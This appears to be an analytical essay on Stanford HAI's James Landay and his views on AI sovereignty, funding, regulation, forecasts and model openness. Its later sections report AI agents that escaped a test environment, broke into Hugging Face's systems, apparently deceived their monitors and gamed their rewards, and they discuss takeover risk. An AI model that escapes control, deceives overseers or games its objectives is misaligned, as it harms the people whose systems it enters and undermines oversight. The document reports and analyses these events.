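The first, Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026), gives four reasons why the term has no agreed definition. The term inherits old, unresolved arguments about control of the internet and data. Governments and companies also use it differently. A government may want independence from other countries, while a company may only want to run AI on its own machines. The meaning also varies between parts of the technology. A country might consider its computing sovereign because the data center is on its soil, because a local firm owns the building,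 or because the chips inside are its own. Finally, governments have different goals, which can conflict. A law that keeps all data inside the country may make AI easier to regulate but make it harder for local scientists to work with colleagues abroad.

Landay and his coauthors therefore advise governments to start by specifying why they want less dependence and in which part of the technology. A country mainly concerned about the privacy of medical records, for example, needs control over where hospitals store them and who can read them, but it doesn't need to manufacture chips. Making everything at home would be too expensive for most countries, and Landay and his coauthors consider it unnecessary.

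In the second paper, *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) reviewed products from five large American companies and a selection of smaller firms around the world. They counted 25 countries where Nvidia had led or supported "AI factories," ready-made data centers for AI, and 18 projects under a program called OpenAI for Countries. Nvidia reportedly makes about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue, from sovereign AI.

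Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) sell three kinds of "sovereign" cloud computing, which offer increasing degrees of separation from the American provider.

| Type of cloud | Example | What dependence remains |
|---|---|---|
| The American company runs it, with added controls | Microsoft lets customers hold the encryption keys to their data | The provider is still subject to US law |
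| A local organization runs it | S3NS, which the French company Thales controls, uses Google's technology | The technology still comes from the US |
| Local staff run it, disconnected from the provider's global network | Google Distributed Cloud, for uses such as defense | Some customers may still be vulnerable if the supplier cuts them off |

Smaller firms don't remove the problem either. For example, Sovereign Australia AI plans a model trained on Australian data for Australian users, but relies on Nvidia's chips. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that these products give countries more control in some respects but often shift their dependence elsewhere or even deepen it. In Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), Landay compared the problem to switching cable companies, except that the customer is a country and the service runs all of its AI.

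He advises governments to manage dependence instead of trying to end it, by building their own capacity where it is critical, buying from abroad where that is more efficient, and keeping the ability to change suppliers. Open models help because a country can run and adapt them itself, although it will usually still need foreign chips.

This is sensible advice, and OpenAI's decision to shelve a data center project in Britain shows why the ability to change suppliers matters. The second paper, though, relies mainly on companies' announcements and counts only projects they market as sovereign. It is a good guide to what governments can buy, but it can't show how much control they get from buying it or how much dependence is too much.

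### Money from industry

The second paper discloses on its last page that HAI has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, four of the five large companies the paper reviews. The paper's advice that governments should accept some dependence on American suppliers is in the interest of all four. Landay is also a consultant to Google.

According to the disclosure, no outside organization sets HAI's research agenda or decides what it publishes. The paper gives some reason to believe this, because Meinhardt and colleagues warn that products from Nvidia, a sponsor, may lock countries in. They also report the accusation that companies are "sovereignty washing," or selling continued dependence as independence.

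HAI gets its funding from individual donors, philanthropic organizations, companies and government grants, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford AI Scholars Find Support for Innovation in a Time of Uncertainty*. AM 920 The Answer's *Why higher ed's AI rush could put corporate interests over public service* argues that universities that turn to corporate money as federal funding falls risk neglecting research that serves the public but doesn't make a profit. The argument is about universities as a whole, but HAI's openness campaign is based on the same distinction between public and commercial research.

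Landay sees HAI's ties to companies as an advantage. At Davos in 2026, he told BCG that HAI can't change the world through papers that only academics read, because "the real change happens through people producing real products." Companies in its affiliates program help pay for research and learn how to design AI responsibly, while researchers learn what problems companies have when they try to use AI.

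That is a reasonable answer to the charge that academic research is out of touch, but it is less reassuring about which questions researchers choose to study. A rule against outside control can stop a sponsor from changing a result, but researchers who learn about AI's problems from companies may still focus on the ones companies want solved. For example, a casino in such a program might ask how to make its automated bar faster, while its cocktail servers would be more likely to ask how the bar has affected their tips.

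## Landay on AI harms, catastrophic risk and regulation, 2024 to 2026

Landay's public comments on the dangers of AI are mostly about harms that people already suffer. In 2024, Stanford HAI ran an interview with him titled *Why This Stanford Expert Isn’t Worried About AI Starting A Nuclear War*. According to a summary of the interview, he said that such extreme dangers would require scientific breakthroughs that weren't in sight. He saw disinformation, deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of people), discrimination and job loss as the pressing harms.

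Landay gave a similar answer in an undated interview with The Economic Times. Moorthy reports in *Real AI threats are disinformation, bias, and lack of transparency* that Landay wasn't worried about superhuman intelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. He was optimistic about AI in health care and education, provided that designers remove the harms and governments regulate it.

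Lack of transparency differs from the other problems on these lists because it stops outsiders from discovering harms rather than causing them directly. Landay told McKinsey that a few large corporations control the leading models and that academics can't build comparable ones to study. He said that the same input can produce different outputs, which makes it hard to guard against mistakes, and that researchers weren't even sure why models make up facts. He added that society was about to build important systems on top of models with "properties that we don't fully understand." He advised companies that use these models to test them very thoroughly and filter their output.

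### SB 1047 and Biden's executive order

In the summer of 2024, California's legislators were debating whether to regulate catastrophic risks from AI. State senator Scott Wiener had written SB 1047 to stop people from using AI to attack critical infrastructure or to develop chemical, nuclear or biological weapons, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. The bill would have required developers to assess their models for such risks and build in an off switch. It would also have set up CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

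The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued in an open letter that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development," Fortune (2024) reported. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, explained why in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* A company that publishes its code can't track how others change it, so it can't promise the off switch will still work. Lemley also thought the risk of rogue AI was "significantly overstated," because people were mistaking AI's ability to sound intelligent for real intelligence.

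Landay commented on the bill in a San Francisco Examiner article that Stanford HAI dates to July 30, 2024. The institute's summary doesn't give his position. Fei-Fei Li, then his fellow co-director, opposed the bill, but he may not have shared her view. He had reasons to support it, since he wanted harmful uses of AI to have legal consequences and academics to have more computing power. But he also favored open models and doubted that catastrophe was near, which are reasons to oppose it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

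President Biden's executive order on AI set safety and reporting requirements. After Donald Trump won the November 2024 election, Landay said, "I would expect the Trump administration to roll some of that back." The Improve the News Foundation dates the quotation to December 23, 2024. Trump went further than Landay expected and revoked the whole order on the first day of his second term.

Trump later signed an order meant to block states from enforcing their own AI rules, according to Eadicicco, Gold and Duffy in *How AI shook the world in 2025 and what comes next*. By the summer of 2026, his administration had partly changed course. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) reports that the administration wanted advance notice of new models and used an export-control order to make Anthropic take two of its models offline. Landay's short prediction covered only the order on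 state rules.

### Jobs and the forecasts for 2026

Landay included job loss in his 2024 list of AI harms. In July 2025, he spoke to the San Francisco Examiner about AI's effects on the workforce for the article *Why AI Is Likely To Change Jobs Rather Than Kill Them*. The headline may not be his view, though it fits his 2024 remarks about radiologists.

The headline could be true of the whole workforce but wrong about people starting their careers. Using data from the payroll company ADP, Erik Brynjolfsson had found weaker employment and earnings among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. He mentions the result in *Stanford AI Experts Predict What Will Happen in 2026* (Lynch, 2025), a collection of forecasts from December 2025. Landay also contributed forecasts to the collection, and they were specific enough to compare with what happened.

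| Landay's forecast for 2026 | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| There will be no AGI | Right under the usual definition, though he didn't give one |
| AI sovereignty will "gain huge steam" | Right; American companies now sell a wide range of products for it |
| Investment in data centers will continue, although it looks like a speculative bubble | Right about investment; the bubble, if it is one, hasn't burst |
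| More companies will say that AI hasn't raised productivity, except in areas such as programming and call centers | Plausible, but hard to check |
| Models will approach a ceiling as good data runs out | Wrong |

The last of these forecasts was his worst. He called it "asymptoting," after a curve that flattens as it nears a limit. He pointed out that some smaller models were already better than huge ones, and that developers were running out of data, much of it poor. He therefore expected them to put more effort into small, carefully chosen datasets. Developers may well have done so, but capabilities kept rising quickly, and size still helped. The two strongest open-weight models of the following summer, both Chinese, were enormous. According to Stanford HAI, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max had 2.4 trillion.

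His productivity forecast has held up better, though perhaps for a different reason. The gap that Brynjolfsson described at HAI's fall conference suggests organizations haven't learned to use capable systems. That would explain disappointing results at many companies even if the models themselves had not reached a limit. Landay had allowed for this when he predicted many failed AI projects and said that "maybe" people would learn from them where to apply AI.

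He also expected AI video to find real uses, after a team of his students made a fairly good film that would normally have needed actors and locations. He was probably right. Stanford HAI's account of AI100, a report on the state of AI published in November 2026, lists synthetic media as an example of a technology that had developed faster than both expectations and governance.

Later in December 2025, Landay told CNN that AI had been "a shiny new object" in earlier years and that people were now "waking up" to some of its benefits and risks. Eadicicco and colleagues give examples of the risks, including lawsuits alleging that chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides. Neither of Landay's earlier lists included emotional harm from chatbots, though by 2025 it was among the best-known complaints about them.

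### Chatbots as doctors

In April 2026, Landay commented on the use of chatbots for medical advice in a New York Times article about patients whose doctors hadn't been able to help them. The Star reprinted the article as *Doctors couldn’t help them. They rolled the dice with AI* (2026). One patient, Margie Smith, a 70-year-old from North Carolina, saw an allergist, three lung specialists, a cardiologist, and an ear, nose and throat doctor. She felt that most of them knew only their own part of the problem, so she turned to chatbots. After various treatments, she now takes far fewer medications.

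One patient's recovery can't show how well AI medical advice works for most people. A study in *Nature Medicine* gave participants made-up medical scenarios and asked them to consult AI tools. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) reports that participants identified the condition only about a third of the time, and that 43% made the right decision about what to do next, such as whether to go to the emergency room. OpenAI says more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about their health.

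Andrew Bean, who studies AI systems, told OPB that people "don't know what they are supposed to be telling the model." If so, part of the problem is in the interface, which is Landay's field. A patient typing into a chatbot about a headache may not realize that it matters whether the pain came on suddenly, which a good doctor would ask. Models have improved since the study, but more medical knowledge alone wouldn't help with this problem, and a model that asks better questions would.

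At the end of May, while state policymakers were divided over how to respond to fears of job losses, Landay again discussed the economy in the San Francisco Examiner, describing how earlier technologies had affected productivity growth. That history is relevant to how much richer a technology makes a country. It is less useful to a worker who has just lost a job, since total output can grow while some people's wages fall.

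### What Landay wants AI companies to disclose

By August 2026, strong Chinese models had set off an argument in Washington over open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. More than 20 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed an open letter warning against "premature restrictions" on them. Landay agreed with the letter's general aim but thought the signers asked for too little. He said someone with the weights can run a model on their own machine but can't see how the developer built it, what it was trained on or why it behaves as it does. He called this "open distribution" rather than an open model.

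He wants AI developers, American and Chinese, to release three things in addition to the weights:

- the code
- the training data, or a thorough account of it that outsiders can audit
- the software tools they used to build the model

This is the top tier of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which ranks models by openness. Landay's reason is that some research is impossible without these materials. For example, researchers studying how training data shapes a model's cultural assumptions can otherwise only prompt the finished model and guess.

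According to Stanford HAI, Landay thinks closed models concentrate risk because hackers can breach them and they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. A few firms also decide who gets access and at what price. He didn't say that closed models are always less safe. He compared a closed model to a "walled garden" that becomes harder to leave the longer someone uses it, because the company holds more of their history. He cited the order against Anthropic as a sign that governments could use access to such models as a bargaining chip.

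He proposed that people should be able to run AI on their own machines, take their data with them when they change providers, and verify who built an AI agent, whom it serves and what it does. Verification would be the most useful of these three remedies against dangerous behavior, but it is also the least developed. A model's published code doesn't show what an agent has done, so verification would also need reliable records of the agent's actions.

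### September 2026: "more transparency, less doomerism"

Fears of catastrophe grew sharply that summer. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and publicly warned about superintelligence. KQED's *How to Parse Escalating Warnings About AI* reports that nearly 1,400 AI workers signed a letter asking for government oversight of their industry. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slowdown. He warned that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026) reports that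 Sam Altman of OpenAI also urged caution.

Landay responded in a San Francisco Examiner article dated September 16, which Stanford HAI lists as *Stanford AI Expert Calls For More Transparency, Less Doomerism*. HAI says he discussed "the latest round of AI doomerism" and how policymakers should respond to it. "Doomerism" is a critical label for the view that AI is likely to cause a human catastrophe, and the word may be the headline writer's or HAI's rather than Landay's. His August proposals to AI developers are the best guide to what he means by transparency.

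There are good reasons to be suspicious of the executives' warnings. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, published the same day, argues that Altman and Amodei talk as if they were passive witnesses to a danger that someone else should prevent, although their own companies are creating it. He calls this misdirection. Legislators who focus on catastrophic risks may neglect the harm that AI products are already causing.

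But this objection doesn't apply to everyone who gave a warning. Coxon quit, and the workers who signed the letter were asking for oversight of their own employers. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a range of competing voices rather than two opposing sides, and a single label hides the differences between them. Even if Amodei has a selfish motive, he could still be right about the agents.

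### Landay's colleagues on the Hugging Face incident

Six days after Landay's article, three of his HAI colleagues discussed the incident on a panel. Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?* reports that Diyi Yang, a computer scientist, saw something familiar in it, since researchers already knew about reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut that satisfies its objective without doing what its developers wanted. She was struck by the scale, with hundreds of agents working together over an extended period.

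Surya Ganguli, an applied physicist, thought groups of LLMs pose a different scientific problem from single chatbots because their interactions can produce entirely new behavior. He said the science of such groups was only beginning and that monitoring them would become more important.

Rob Reich, a political scientist and an associate director of HAI, was more worried by what looked like deliberate deception than by the coordination. He based this concern on forensic reports by METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks. Because nobody has a mature science for explaining how the most advanced models behave, he said, "I think we have genuine cause for concern."

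Landay and the panel agree on part of the remedy. The panelists' proposals included greater transparency, independent testing, public oversight and designing systems for safety first. Reich's concern is also compatible with "less doomerism" if Landay objects only to confident predictions of disaster. He and Reich would disagree if Landay still thinks, as he did in 2024, that the serious dangers won't arise without a scientific breakthrough.

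The incident also complicates Landay's idea of transparency. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says OpenAI told the public and the European Union's AI Office what had happened. It also cites assessments that US state laws may be poorly equipped for such events. Outside investigators then published their own reports. These disclosures and reports depended on records of what the agents did, which aren't on Landay's August list. Training data and code might help researchers explain the behavior afterward, but Hugging Face couldn't have learned from them that someone was in its systems.

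Full openness could also make such an incident harder to stop, because a developer can't recall published weights. Lemley objected similarly to the off switch in SB 1047, and his objection applies more strongly to agents that can break into other companies' systems.

Grayson (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*, reported that Reich appeared on campus in November with Coxon, who urged slower development. The same month, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years," according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Christiano's argument starts from the problem Yang described, which is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and models are learning to game the grading.

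The incident supports the first part of that argument much better than the last. It shows that agents can pursue a goal in ways their developers didn't intend and hide what they are doing. To take over, they would also have to keep control of many systems for a long time while people tried to stop them. Three years is a guess about how soon agents will be able to do that, but they are closer than they seemed in 2024.

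### The 2024 argument after the events of 2026

Landay's narrow claim about nuclear war still holds. The agents broke into an AI company's systems, not a weapons system, and nothing about the incident suggests that AI is about to start a nuclear war. His list of present harms was incomplete, but those he named, including deepfakes and discrimination, are still as serious as they were before this new danger appeared.

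The argument about breakthroughs has held up much less well. Either researchers made the necessary breakthroughs within two years, or agents could escape a test and deceive people without them. In both cases, "not in sight" was a poor guide to how much time was left. Landay's forecast that models were approaching a ceiling failed in the same way, because he assumed the limits he could see would last.

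Landay's argument about transparency has become stronger, but it weakens his reassurance. If academics can't study the leading models and even their developers don't fully understand them, nobody is in a good position to say that a dangerous ability is far away. Landay could reply that nobody can say it is close either, which is a fair reason to distrust anyone who gives a date for a catastrophe. But the same uncertainty is also a reason to prepare for one.

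Some policies could address both Landay's list and Christiano's warning. An independent auditor with access to a company's models and records could test whether a hiring system discriminates and whether an agent deceives its monitors. The two concerns conflict more over publishing a model's weights. Publication would help outside researchers test for discrimination, but it would make it impossible to recall an agent found to deceive its monitors.
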